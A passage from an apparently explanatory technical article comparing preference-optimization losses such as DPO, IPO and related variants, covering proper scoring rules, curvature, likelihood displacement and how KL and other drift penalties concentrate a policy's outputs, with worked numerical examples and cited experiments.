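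With two possible answers, a policy can always reach the best margin, so the shape of the loss curve doesn't affect the final policy. With more than two, the policy may not be able to reach the best margin, so the shape can matter.

### More than two answers

Each answer has one log-ratio and every margin is the difference between two of them, so the margins of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero, even though the raters' log-odds for those pairs may not.

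Suppose that 80% of raters prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C, and 80% prefer A to C. These preferences give a consistent ranking, but no policy can match all three percentages, however large the network. An 80% preference has log-odds of 1.39, so if A leads B by 1.39 and B leads C by 1.39, A must lead C by 2.77, which would mean a 94% preference. Wills and colleagues define a triangle's curl as the amount by which the log-odds around it fail to cancel, and prove that the curl is zero for all triangles exactly when the Bradley-Terry model holds. They also show that, with a flexible enough model, the gap between DPO's average loss and the ideal can be reduced to at most one twenty-fourth of the average squared curl. If no preference comes too close to unanimity and the model's scores are bounded, the gap is also at least a fixed fraction of the average squared curl, so more capacity cannot close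 it.

In the example, with equally common pairs, DPO produces margins that imply a 73% preference for A over B, the same for B over C, and 87% for A over C. With β = 1 and a uniform reference, its policy gives A 66% of the time, B 25% and C 9%. The Savage loss has the same link but produces margins that imply 75% for A over B and for B over C, and 90% for A over C. Its policy gives A 69% of the time. The log score, which DPO uses, leads to the slightly more cautious compromise, as it did for the forecaster who had to choose between two inaccurate reports.

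The squared loss has a simpler solution. Azar and colleagues prove that its minimum depends on each answer's average win rate w(y), the chance that a rater prefers y to a random opponent from the pool that supplied the training pairs. In the notation used here,

π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(2w(y)/β).

The proof assumes that both answers in a pair are drawn independently from that pool, but it does not assume Bradley-Terry preferences. If an answer paired with itself counts as half a win, A wins 70% of the time in the example, B 50% and C 30%. With β = 1 and a uniform reference, the policy gives them 47%, 32% and 21% of the time. The target therefore depends on the pool, and replacing strong answers with weak ones changes the win rates and so the policy, even if no rater changes their mind about any pair. Under Bradley-Terry preferences, DPO's target does not depend on the pool,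 because DPO can match the preference probabilities of every pair at once.

Even where Bradley-Terry fails, DPO and IPO put answers in the same order, by average win rate, despite their different links. They differ in how far apart they place the answers. For DPO, setting the slope of the average loss to zero for each answer shows that, at the minimum, the answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Since a higher log-ratio always means a higher predicted win rate against the same opponents, DPO's log-ratios rank the answers by their actual average win rates.

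This conflicts with an experiment by Azar and colleagues, who trained policies on four answers whose preferences contain a cycle. The fourth answer beats each of the others 75% of the time. The first beats the second 99% of the time but loses to the third and fourth 75% of the time. IPO settled on the fourth answer, while DPO at a coefficient of 0.1 settled on the first, which they attribute to the 99% preference. If every pair is equally common, however, the fourth answer has the highest average win rate (69%, against 50% for the first), and the policy that exactly minimises DPO's loss picks it about 5,000 times as often as the first. The reported choice presumably comes from how they sampled or trained rather than from the policy that DPO aims at.

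### Proper losses without convexity

Most variants of DPO keep f convex. Zhou and colleagues' main theorem shows that every strictly monotone f is compatible with the theory of proper scoring rules. In the notation used here, that means f must be strictly decreasing in z. For any such f, and any strictly increasing function that turns margins into probabilities, some strictly proper loss has f as one of its two halves.

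A proper loss for a yes/no forecast q has one charge, c₁(q), for when raters pick the first answer and another, c₂(q), for when they pick the second. Given a falling c₁, choose c₂ so that its slope is −c₁′(q) · q/(1 − q). The slope of the average charge is then

c₁′(q) · (η − q)/(1 − q).

Since c₁′ is negative, the average loss falls while q is below η and rises once q is above it, so the only minimum is at q = η. This argument relies on c₁ decreasing, not on its curvature, so convexity is unnecessary. The result holds for the logistic, exponential and Savage losses.

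IPO's squared loss falls until z = 1 and then rises again, so it penalises a policy for favouring the chosen answer too much. No half of a proper loss can behave this way. In the slope formula above, 1 − q, G″ and dq/dz are never negative, so f can never rise. The hinge loss never rises, but it is flat beyond z = 1 and so fails the strict version of the condition. The squared loss still recovers η despite falling outside the theorem, because its best z, 2η − 1, is different for every η. It also meets the weaker definition used by Agarwal and colleagues, under which a loss is proper if its minimum depends on η through some fixed function.

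The theorem also guarantees less about the trained policy than the word "proper" suggests, because it concerns only one half of the loss. Take the exponential loss and read σ(z) as the preference probability. If the loss is e^(−z) when raters pick the first answer, the matching loss when they pick the second is z, and this pair has its minimum at σ(z) = η. Preference training instead applies the same f in both cases, which gives e^(−z) and e^z and moves the minimum to half the log-odds. With an 80% preference, σ(z) is then 0.67. For DPO and the Savage loss, the minimum does give σ(z) = η, because each combines a symmetric scoring rule with the link σ(z).

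Zhou and colleagues conclude that a designer can pick any qualifying f without committing to a particular model of human choice. Their model is broader than Bradley-Terry and allows raters to decline to choose. The half-loss problem limits how much this freedom helps someone predict how bold the policy will be, because f alone determines the best margin and the choice model only changes which probability that margin corresponds to.

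The choice of drift penalty is much more constrained. Zhou and colleagues reason that developers train in rounds, so the policy from one round should be the best starting point for the next. They therefore require the penalty to measure the excess of a proper loss over its minimum, as the KL penalty does for the log score. They prove that with three or more answers, the log score is the only proper loss that is separable, meaning that the loss on an answer depends only on that answer's probability.

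A short argument shows why, at least for smooth charges. At an honest report, shifting a little probability from one answer to another must leave the average charge unchanged, so pᵢ · cᵢ′(pᵢ) must be the same for every answer i. Now hold p₁ fixed and move probability between the second and third answers. Since p₁ · c₁′(p₁) stays the same, p₂ · c₂′(p₂) must too, even though p₂ changes. It must therefore be constant, and the only functions c with p · c′(p) constant are multiples of log p plus a constant. This argument needs at least three answers; with two, the Brier score is separable too.

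Separability lets DPO compute a margin from the probabilities of the two answers in the pair. A designer who wants a different penalty can keep much of this advantage by scoring each possible answer as a separate yes/no forecast. Zhou and colleagues interpret ORPO this way. None of this restricts the preference loss f, which scores a choice between only two answers.

They also tried a non-convex loss in what they call a toy experiment. It equals e^(−z) for z above log(2/a), where a is a constant, and levels off at a below that point, so no single pair can produce a loss greater than a. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, for 200 steps of eight comparisons each, and another model judged its answers against those of a model trained with the plain exponential loss. Averaged over two runs, the model trained with the non-convex loss won 44.6% of the judged comparisons with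 a = 10, 54.5% with a = 6 and 53.0% with a = 3. The differences are small and the test was short, so the results show little more than that training with a non-convex loss is feasible, and the researchers draw no firm conclusions. They measured the quality of the answers, not their boldness.

How bold the policy becomes depends on whether the raters' odds exceed a²/4. Below that threshold, the best z is half the log-odds, as for the exponential loss. Above it, the average loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and there is no finite minimum at any β. The threshold is a preference of only 69% for a = 3, 90% for a = 6, and 96% for a = 10. With a = 3 and perfect optimization, a preference shared by seven raters in ten would drive the other answer's probability toward zero. The loss is strictly monotone, so the theorem covers it.

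### What properness leaves open about boldness

Some variants of DPO subtract a constant γ inside the loss, replacing f(z) with f(z − γ), so that the loss stays high until the chosen answer leads by more. Zhou and colleagues show that their framework accommodates this offset, though it changes the target policy. With DPO's logistic loss, an 80% preference and γ = 1, the z that minimizes the expected loss rises from 1.39 to 2.15. For two answers, a uniform reference and β = 1, the policy then gives the preferred answer 90% of the time instead of 80%.

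Even when the loss has no offset and both of its halves are correct, it is proper for the forecast σ(βρ), not for the policy's own probabilities. Under DPO with β = 0.1 and a 60% preference, the forecast at the minimum is exactly 0.6, which matches the raters. But the same policy, starting from a uniform reference, gives the preferred answer 98% of the time.

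## What does the curvature of the loss change in practice?

A loss's target margin depends on the preference probability, which can't be determined from a single label per pair. If 80% of raters would prefer answer A to answer B, a single rater has an 80% chance of picking A, and the dataset then looks the same as if everyone preferred A. Three raters would not reliably distinguish these cases either, since all three would pick A about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

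### When one label looks like a unanimous preference

Azar and colleagues analyze how such a label affects DPO. Because the recorded preference probability is 1, the logistic loss keeps falling as z grows, so no finite margin minimizes it. Raising β doesn't help, because the margin ρ is z/β, which is infinite at any β when z is infinite. A policy that minimizes the loss therefore never gives answer B, although a fifth of raters prefer it.

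The squared loss reaches its minimum for this pair at z = 1, so the margin stops growing at 1/β. With two answers, a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the policy gives A 73% of the time. The true preference would have led to 65%, so the single label still makes the policy bolder, but only to a limited extent. At β = 10, the policy gives A 52% of the time.

Azar and colleagues demonstrated the difference with three answers and three recorded comparisons: A over B, B over C, and A over C. They trained for 18,000 steps at several strengths of regularization. At every strength, DPO ended up always giving A, while IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference policy as the regularization grew. At the exact minimum of IPO's squared loss, the policy gives A 56% of the time, B 29% and C 15% when β = 1, and 36%, 33% and 31% when β = 10. DPO also drives the probability of an answer that never wins a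 comparison toward zero. They expect this to be the more common problem in real data, because a small dataset contains many answers that appear only once or twice.

In a training run of limited length, β still matters for DPO because it affects how fast the margin grows. Suppose plain gradient descent updates ρ directly, starting from a uniform reference policy. Raising the preferred answer's probability to 99% then takes about 100 units of training time at β = 1, about 2,450 at β = 2, and about 10¹⁸ at β = 10. A large β would therefore keep the policy near the reference for any practical length of training. But Azar and colleagues used Adam, which scales its steps by the recent size of the gradients and so undoes much of this slowdown.

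Fitting the same labels exactly would also require infinite reward differences in a separately trained reward model. In practice, developers regularize the reward model and it underfits the labels, so its reward differences stay finite. The KL penalty can then limit how far the policy moves from the reference policy. With a reward difference of 3 and β = 1, the policy's odds of producing the preferred response over the other rise to about 20 times the reference policy's. Azar and colleagues argue that DPO skips the reward model and so loses this protection, though stopping training early can partly replace it.

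This applies to a language model only to the extent that it memorizes individual labels. If a network cannot distinguish between a hundred similar pairs, 80 with one label and 20 with the other, the labels act like an 80% preference, and the logistic loss is again minimized at a finite margin. The margin grows without bound only if the network has enough capacity and training time to fit each label separately.

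### Curvature at the start and the tail afterwards

Tang and colleagues compare the losses by expanding f around ρ = 0, where training begins:

f(βρ) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)βρ + ½f″(0)β²ρ².

The slope f′(0) is negative, so the middle term pushes the margin up. The last term grows with the square of the margin and pulls the policy back toward the reference. For a recorded pair, the two terms balance at ρ = |f′(0)|/(f″(0)β). Near the start of training, every smooth loss with positive curvature at zero therefore behaves like the squared loss with β multiplied by |f″(0)/f′(0)|.

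The curvature f″(0) alone is a poor guide because it depends on the arbitrary scale of the loss. Dividing it by the slope removes that scale, as in Pratt's measure of risk aversion.

The table gives this ratio and how strongly each loss pushes on a pair whose margin is far from its starting value. The pushes are scaled so that the push at z = 0 is 1, and a negative push lowers the margin.

| Loss | Curvature ÷ slope at z = 0 | Push at z = −5 | Push at z = 5 |
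|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.013 |
| Savage | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.0004 |
| Squared (IPO) | 1 | 6 | −4 |
| Exponential | 1 | 148 | 0.007 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Tang and colleagues repeated the three-answer test with six losses at β = 1. The policy converged to always giving the best answer under the logistic, exponential and Savage losses, but it stayed closer to the reference under the squared loss, the hinge loss and a truncated squared loss that is flat beyond z = 1. Two predictions based on the ratio therefore fail later in training: that the exponential loss should restrain the policy as strongly as the squared loss does, and that the hinge loss should not restrain it at all.

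The two groups differ in the tail, the shape of f at large positive z. The logistic, exponential and Savage losses keep falling as z grows, so they always push the margin a little higher. The hinge and truncated squared losses stop pushing at z = 1, and the squared loss pushes the margin back down beyond that point. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives the corresponding result for single training pairs, showing that a pair the model has already learned well has almost no influence under DPO and exactly none under SLiC.

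The quadratic term restrains the policy only on answers in the dataset, whereas the KL penalty averages over answers the policy gives. Tang and colleagues prove that the two have the same gradient if the pairs come from the current policy. With a fixed dataset, they can differ. In a summarization run, they moved together closely while the policy was near the reference, but much less closely once a small β had let it drift away.

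Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Linear-DPO* that image generators trained with DPO stop improving too early because the loss flattens while fine visual detail still needs many small updates. They replaced the sigmoid weight on each pair with a linear weight that never drops below a small positive constant, and report better images from three models. They also changed the reference model during training and removed β from the size of the update, so the gain may not come from the shape of the weight alone.

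### When the policy is confidently wrong

At z = −5, the policy strongly favours the rejected answer. As z falls further, the magnitude of the gradient grows exponentially under the exponential loss and linearly under the squared loss. It is nearly constant under the logistic loss, exactly constant under the hinge loss, and close to zero under the Savage loss.

How strongly the loss should push when the policy confidently disagrees with a label depends on why they disagree. If the policy has made a mistake, a strong push corrects it. But if 80% of raters prefer A, one label in five favours B, and a policy that has learned the majority view will look confidently wrong on the pairs labelled B. A strong push then lets a few dissenting or careless labels dominate an update.

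These dissenting labels also stop the margin from growing when a loss has no turning point of its own. When the policy favours A by z = 5, a label for B pushes 148 times as hard as a label for A under the logistic loss, and about 22,000 times as hard under the exponential loss. The ratio is also 148 under the Savage loss, but both pushes are so weak at z = 5 that a policy that has overshot will return very slowly. Two losses with the same target margin can therefore leave one policy bolder than the other after the same number of steps.

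### A guarantee that depends on curvature

Training never reaches the exact minimum, and Agarwal and colleagues ask how far the trained policy can be from the policy that minimizes the loss. Suppose the trained policy's average loss is ε above the minimum. If the loss has curvature c around the minimum, an error of δ in the margin raises the loss by at least about cδ²/2, so the average squared error is at most 2ε/c. When the loss is flat, the margins can therefore be far off even if the loss is close to its minimum.

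Their theorem turns this into a bound on the distance between policies:

average KL(π*, π) ≤ √(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + (e^R/2) · Cε/c.

π* is a policy that has the loss's best margin on every pair. C is small when the dataset covers the answers that π* tends to give, and R limits the size of the margins. The squared loss has constant curvature, but the logistic loss has curvature σ(z)σ(−z), which falls from 0.25 at z = 0 to 0.0066 at z = 5. As a DPO policy's margins grow, its bound loosens in two ways, because c shrinks and e^R grows.

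This favours the squared loss, but not decisively, because a looser upper bound does not prove that the policy is worse. The target π* also differs between the losses, so the bound limits how far a policy can be from its own loss's target but does not show which target is better. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the squared loss corresponds to a less realistic model of preferences, in which the preference probability is a linear function of the reward difference.

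### Two summarization experiments

Agarwal and colleagues tested the prediction on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries that people have compared. They trained a 770-million-parameter model for 20,000 steps and used another language model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, to compare its summaries with those of the starting policy. Under the logistic loss, quality peaked at about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while under the squared loss it rose at a similar rate and remained stable.

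By the end of training, the average margin was about 73 under DPO and 4.7 under IPO. Relative to the reference policy, DPO had raised the odds of the chosen summary over the rejected one by a factor of more than 10³¹, and IPO had raised them by a factor of about 100. The curvature at those margins was 0.00066 for DPO's logistic loss and 2.0 for IPO's squared loss.

Tang and colleagues reached a different conclusion on a similar task. They trained policies with six losses and a range of β, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model both to label the training summaries and to judge the results. For every loss, quality first rose and then fell as the policy drifted from the reference. The curves of win rate against KL divergence looked alike, with similar peaks at similar amounts of drift.

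The squared and truncated squared losses did best with β at about 1, and most of the others at about 10. The ratio at the start predicts that the best β should differ only by a factor of two between DPO and IPO, and not at all between the exponential and squared losses. At large β, the exponential loss allowed about as much drift as the logistic and Savage losses, and the squared loss allowed less, which again suggests that the tail matters more than the curvature at zero. In a further test with the original human labels and a different judge, all the losses did best with β between 0.1 and 1, and again performed about equally well.

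Both sets of results can hold because the researchers asked different questions. Tang and colleagues pooled checkpoints from every β and every stage of training to see what quality each loss can reach at a given drift, while Agarwal and colleagues followed individual runs over time. A DPO run that peaks at 2,000 steps and then collapses would contribute one point near the top of Tang and colleagues' curve and many more along its decline.

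Agarwal and colleagues also used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, three to ten times that in Tang and colleagues' drift experiment, so the same number of steps could move the policy much further. They tried β only at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, and they show results for DPO at 0.1 and IPO at 0.5. By the ratio at the start, this is like comparing two squared losses whose β differs by a factor of ten. This difference in restraint cannot explain the whole gap, however, because IPO did about as well at 0.1 and DPO did no better at the larger values.

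The squared loss thus seems to tolerate a high learning rate or an overly long run better, but not to produce better summaries when each run stops at its best point. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) compares IPO, which uses the squared loss, with DPO and SLiC in models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. It finds that all three over-optimize, meaning that quality declines when training changes the policy too much.

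Later head-to-head tests support the view that tuning removes most of the difference. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2025) compared eight methods, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. On TL;DR with a 3-billion-parameter model, DPO won 91.2% of comparisons and IPO won 91.4%. On ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, they won 19.0% and 19.1% respectively with an 8-billion-parameter model.

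Whether the loss was pairwise or pointwise mattered more than its curvature. Pairwise losses, such as DPO and IPO, depend only on the gap between the two answers' scores, while pointwise losses raise the chosen answer's score and lower the rejected one's separately. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the four pairwise methods had win rates of 19.0% to 21.5% on ArenaHard, compared with 13.5% to 17.3% for the four pointwise methods. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the two groups were hard to tell apart.

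The source of the answers can also matter. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) kept the IPO loss fixed and changed only where the pairs came from. On four datasets, at the same drift from the reference policy, policies that trained on their own fresh answers generally did better than policies trained on a fixed set. These comparisons measure quality and drift, so they don't show whether the losses produce differently calibrated models.

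### When both answers become less likely

Widening the gap in log probability between the chosen and rejected answers lowers a pairwise loss, even if the chosen answer becomes less likely. Suppose a policy gives each of two answers 10% of the time. If training lowers the chosen answer to 5% and the rejected one to 1%, the gap rises from 0 to log 5, about 1.6, and the loss falls. The policy has also moved 14 percentage points of probability to answers that no rater compared.

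In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of the chosen answers. They produced it by training three small models with DPO on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers. In every run, the probability of the preferred token dropped at some point by between 0.21 and 0.96. When they trained a model to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" often rose sharply.

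The cause is how a language model scores tokens. It represents the prompt and each token as vectors, or lists of numbers. A token's score is the inner product of its vector with the prompt's, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. Training on a pair moves the prompt's vector along the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens are similar, the subtraction cancels what their vectors share, and moving in the remaining direction may raise another token's score more than the chosen token's.

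In an invented example, the vectors for "No", "Never" and "Yes" are (2, 1), (3, 0) and (−2, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 1). A step in that direction changes the score of "No" by −1, of "Never" by −3 and of "Yes" by +3. The step reduces the loss because it widens the margin of "No" over "Never" by 2, but it raises only the score of "Yes".

The effect can partly undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of the model's own answers. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. The model's refusal rate on the unsafe prompts in the training set fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Google's Gemma-2B-IT, it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

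A loss whose slope reaches zero or changes sign can limit the displacement but cannot prevent it. For a single pair, the gradient of f(βρ) is βf′(βρ) times the gradient of ρ, so the choice of loss can scale or reverse a step but cannot otherwise change its direction. Razin and colleagues found similar displacement with IPO. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the probabilities of both summaries fell mildly under the squared loss and steeply under the logistic loss.

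Displacement can also make a policy more extreme. Suppose a policy gives three answers 80%, 15% and 5% of the time, and training only pushes down the third. In a softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, a gradient step raises each other answer's score in proportion to its current probability. After a step of size 1, the probabilities are about 90%, 9% and 1%, so the first answer has taken probability from the second as well as the third, although training didn't directly target the first or second. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes this "squeezing effect" as most harmful when the rejected answer is already very unlikely, since pushing it down further teaches little about preferences.

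DPO also pushes the chosen answer up, and at the first token the side effects of the upward and downward pushes cancel exactly. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) explains that they stop cancelling once the answers differ, because later tokens in the two answers follow different text, so the upward push on the chosen answer no longer offsets the downward push on the rejected one. Probability can then collect on whatever was already most likely under the model.

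Most of the proposed remedies leave f unchanged. *Gradient-Gated DPO* weakens the push on rejected answers that have become very improbable, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the penalty for drift. Razin and colleagues changed the data, keeping only the 5% of pairs whose two answers had the least similar internal representations in the model. Training on these pairs prevented the fall in refusals, and raised the refusal rate more than adding a term that directly rewards the chosen answers did.

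## How do the reward scale and the KL penalty concentrate a policy's outputs?

The best policy for the KL-regularized objective multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r(y)/β), up to a common factor, so small reward differences can concentrate the policy heavily when β is small. This exponential does not by itself mean that the policy is risk-seeking, even though it resembles a risk-seeking gambler's utility function.

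### The value of the best policy

Let Z be the average of exp(r(y)/β) over the reference policy's answers, so that the best policy is π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, compares it with an arbitrary policy π. Averaging log(π(y)/π*(y)) over the answers of π gives

KL(π, π*) = KL(π, π_ref) − (average reward of π)/β + log Z.

Multiplying by β and rearranging,

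average reward of π − β · KL(π, π_ref) = β log Z − β · KL(π, π*).

The left side is the objective. On the right side only the last term depends on π, and it is zero only when π equals π*. The highest possible value of the objective is therefore

β log Z = β log(average of exp(r/β)).

The maximum value of the KL-penalized objective is β log E[exp(r/β)], where the expectation is over the reference policy's answers. A person with utility exp(r/β) would accept this much certain reward in exchange for a random draw from those answers. Such a person is risk-seeking because the utility steepens as r grows. Pratt's measure of risk aversion, −u″/u′, equals −1/β, so the person is more risk-seeking when β is small. The maximum value is close to the average reward when β is large and approaches the highest reward as β falls toward zero.

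Suppose a prompt asks for a reply to an invitation, and the reference policy writes a joke half the time and a plain reply the other half. Half of its jokes are good and earn a reward of 1, the rest are bad and earn 0, and every plain reply earns 0.5. Jokes and plain replies therefore have the same average reward. But at β = 0.5, the average of exp(r/β) is (1 + e²)/2 = 4.19 for jokes and e = 2.72 for plain replies, so the best policy jokes 1.54 times as often as it replies plainly. At β = 0.1, it jokes 74 times as often.

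### A preference for choice, not for gambles

The policy benefits from the variety of jokes because it can select among them. At β = 0.5 it produces each good joke e² (about 7.4) times as often as a bad one that is equally likely under the reference policy, so its jokes earn 0.88 on average instead of 0.5. Subtracting the KL penalty of 0.16 leaves a value of 0.72. The value of plain replies stays at 0.5 because there is nothing to select among.

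Now suppose instead that no joke is good or bad in advance, and each one earns 1 or 0 by chance, depending on who reads it. The policy cannot select for the readings that earn 1. Every joke has an expected reward of 0.5, so the best policy jokes exactly as often as it replies plainly, at any β. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives a form of the optimum that covers this case, using the expected payoff V(a) of an action a in place of the reward.

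The KL-regularized policy is therefore risk-neutral toward uncertainty about a single answer's reward, because only the average reward matters. Ordinary RLHF discards the spread of possible rewards even before policy training starts, since the reward model gives each answer one number. A developer who wants a different risk attitude has to add a risk measure.

### Reward differences relative to β

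GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, study the odds between two answers at the optimum:

log(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Raters' choices fix the scale of a Bradley-Terry reward, since a difference of 1.1 corresponds to a 75% preference, but a programmer who writes a reward function by hand can pick any scale. GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as a common value of β in reinforcement learning. With that β, if two answers are equally likely under the reference policy, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other.

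With a KL penalty, the optimal policy gives every answer some probability if the reference policy does, but that probability can be so small (10⁻⁴³, for example) that the answer will never appear in practice. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* correctly proves that the probability is above zero, but this is not enough to support its conclusion that the KL penalty prevents collapse.

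If two answers earn the same reward, the last term is zero and their odds stay as they were in the reference policy, so a correct solution that starts out fifteen times rarer than another stays fifteen times rarer at any β. If the rarer answer earns more, the two are equally likely at one value of β. In a simulation, GX-Chen and colleagues gave one group of answers a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference policy, and another group a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula predicts a switch at β = 0.25/1.90 = 0.132, and the trained policy switched to the rarer, higher-reward answers between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

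The effect of a given β also depends on how good the model already is. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the optimal policy's odds of answering correctly are e^(1/β) times the reference policy's odds. Dymetman calculates that reaching 90% correct answers requires β = 0.23 if the reference policy is right 10% of the time, and β = 0.45 if it is right half of the time.

### Curvature over win probabilities

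Azar and colleagues derive the KL-regularized objective from preferences instead of rewards, in a general form they call ΨPO. An answer y meets an opponent y′ drawn from a comparison pool, and P(y, y′) is the chance that a rater prefers y. A non-decreasing function Ψ converts that chance into a score. The objective is the policy's average score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy, and its optimum is

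π(y) proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(average of Ψ(P(y, y′))/β).

An answer's win probability depends on which opponent is drawn, so each answer is a gamble over win probabilities, with Ψ as the utility function. The curvature of Ψ determines whether variation in win probability across opponents raises or lowers the answer's score.

The identity, Ψ(q) = q, is linear and therefore risk-neutral. It gives the objective behind the IPO loss, where β is the coefficient that Azar and colleagues call τ. The logit, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), has second derivative (2q − 1)/(q(1 − q))², which is positive above one half and negative below it. It is therefore risk-seeking about win probabilities when an answer usually wins and risk-averse when it usually loses.

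Suppose answer X beats every opponent 75% of the time, while answer Y beats half of the opponents 99% of the time and the other half 51% of the time. Both win 75% of comparisons on average, so the identity scores them equally. The logit gives X a score of 1.10 and Y an average score of 2.32, the same as an answer that beats every opponent 91% of the time. If the reference policy produces X and Y equally often, the optimal policy under the logit produces Y 3.4 times as often as X at β = 1, and nearly 200,000 times as often at β = 0.1. The order reverses for answers that usually lose, so an answer that beats every opponent 25% of the time scores higher than one that beats half of them 1% of the time and the other half 49% of the time.

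This example cannot occur under Bradley-Terry preferences. If X beats every opponent equally often, all the opponents have the same reward, so Y must also beat them all equally often. In general, the Bradley-Terry log-odds of y over y′ are r(y) − r(y′), so the average logit score of y is r(y) minus a constant that is the same for every answer. Azar and colleagues use this to show that the logit objective, RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy under Bradley-Terry preferences.

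DPO and the logit objective differ when preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. The minimum of DPO's loss orders log-ratios by average win rate, so if X and Y tie against each other, DPO raises or lowers both probabilities by the same factor, despite Y's lopsided victories. The logit's convexity is therefore a property of an idealized objective and does not show that DPO itself is risk-seeking about win probabilities.

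DPO's margins, like the logit, have no upper limit, so unanimous labels push them to infinity. On the logit scale, raising a win probability from 99% to 99.9% is as large an increase as raising it from 50% to 91%. A bounded Ψ limits how much training can change the odds between two answers. With the identity, scores lie between 0 and 1, so the odds can change by a factor of at most e^(1/β). That factor is 2.7 at β = 1 but about 22,000 at β = 0.1, so even a bounded score can produce a very concentrated policy if β is small.

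### Other penalties for drift

The exponential comes from the KL penalty, and a different penalty produces a different tilt. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use the chi-squared divergence, which is half the average of (π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)² over the reference policy's answers. Setting the derivative of the new objective to zero gives

π(y)/π_ref(y) = (r(y) − λ)/β,

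or zero if the right side is negative, where the constant λ makes the probabilities add up to one. The ratio now grows in a straight line with the reward.

DPO's derivation requires every answer to keep some probability, which the chi-squared penalty alone does not guarantee, so Huang and colleagues add the KL penalty back. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. It replaces log(π/π_ref) in the margin with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref) and limits the size of the resulting margin. If rewards range from 0 to R, the optimal policy under the combined penalty can raise an answer's probability by a factor of at most about 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) under the KL penalty alone.

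The direction of the KL divergence offers another choice. The usual penalty, KL(π, π_ref), averages over the trained policy's answers and goes by the name of reverse KL. Forward KL, KL(π_ref, π), averages over the reference policy's answers. Textbooks describe reverse KL as "mode-seeking", because a distribution fitted with it tends to settle on one peak of its target, and forward KL as "mass-covering". GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this intuition concerns fitting a simple distribution to a fixed, complicated target. In a penalty, the direction changes the target itself. With forward KL the optimum becomes

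π(y) = β · π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward.

The table applies each penalty to two examples. The first is the choice between jokes and plain replies, in the version with good and bad jokes. In the second, one answer earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, and the reference policy gives that answer one time in a thousand.

| Penalty | Factor applied to π_ref(y) | Jokes per plain reply at β = 0.5 | New probability of the rare answer at β = 0.1 |
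|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | exp(r/β)/Z | 1.54 | 96% |
| Forward KL | β/(Λ − r) | 1.90 | 90% |
| Chi-squared | (r − λ)/β, or 0 if negative | 1.00 | 1.1% |
| Chi-squared and reverse KL (χPO) | the z for which z + log z = (r − λ)/β | 1.07 | 0.9% |

The chi-squared penalty alone removes the jokes' advantage because its factor is linear in the reward, so a group's share depends only on its average reward as long as no answer's factor falls below zero. At β = 0.5 the factor for bad jokes is exactly zero. At a smaller β it cannot fall further, so the jokes regain an advantage.

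The last column shows why Huang and colleagues prefer their penalty. A reward model trained on the reference policy's answers is least reliable on answers that policy seldom gives. Let C be the average of π/π_ref over the trained policy's answers. If the reward model's root-mean-square error is ε on the reference policy's answers, its average error on the trained policy's answers is at most √C · ε, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. In the example, √C is about 30 under reverse KL and 1.03 under χPO. The chi-squared divergence equals (C − 1)/2, so penalizing it directly limits the effect of the reward model's errors.

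They call this pessimism, and prove that χPO needs only enough data to cover the good policy one hopes to match, whereas the known guarantees for DPO require data that cover every policy it might choose. The best β still depends on quantities that a developer doesn't know. Pessimism differs from risk aversion because it applies only to answers that the data barely cover, and a reward known to depend on a coin flip still counts at its average. The drawback, also shown in the table, is that χPO gives the rare answer less than 1% of the time even if that answer is the best one.

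Forward KL keeps much more probability on low-reward answers than reverse KL does. For two equally likely answers with rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 0.001, reverse KL makes the odds in favor of the higher-reward answer e¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1, while forward KL makes them about 2,000 to 1, which is still concentrated. Forward KL also leaves the odds between equally good answers unchanged.

Some developers may have used forward KL without intending to. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, generates several answers per prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It estimates the KL penalty from sampled tokens. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) lists the common estimators and shows that the one in GRPO equals reverse KL on average but has the gradient of forward KL. Since training follows the gradient, an experiment with "KL regularization"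 may not test the penalty its designers intended.

### Collapse under right-or-wrong rewards

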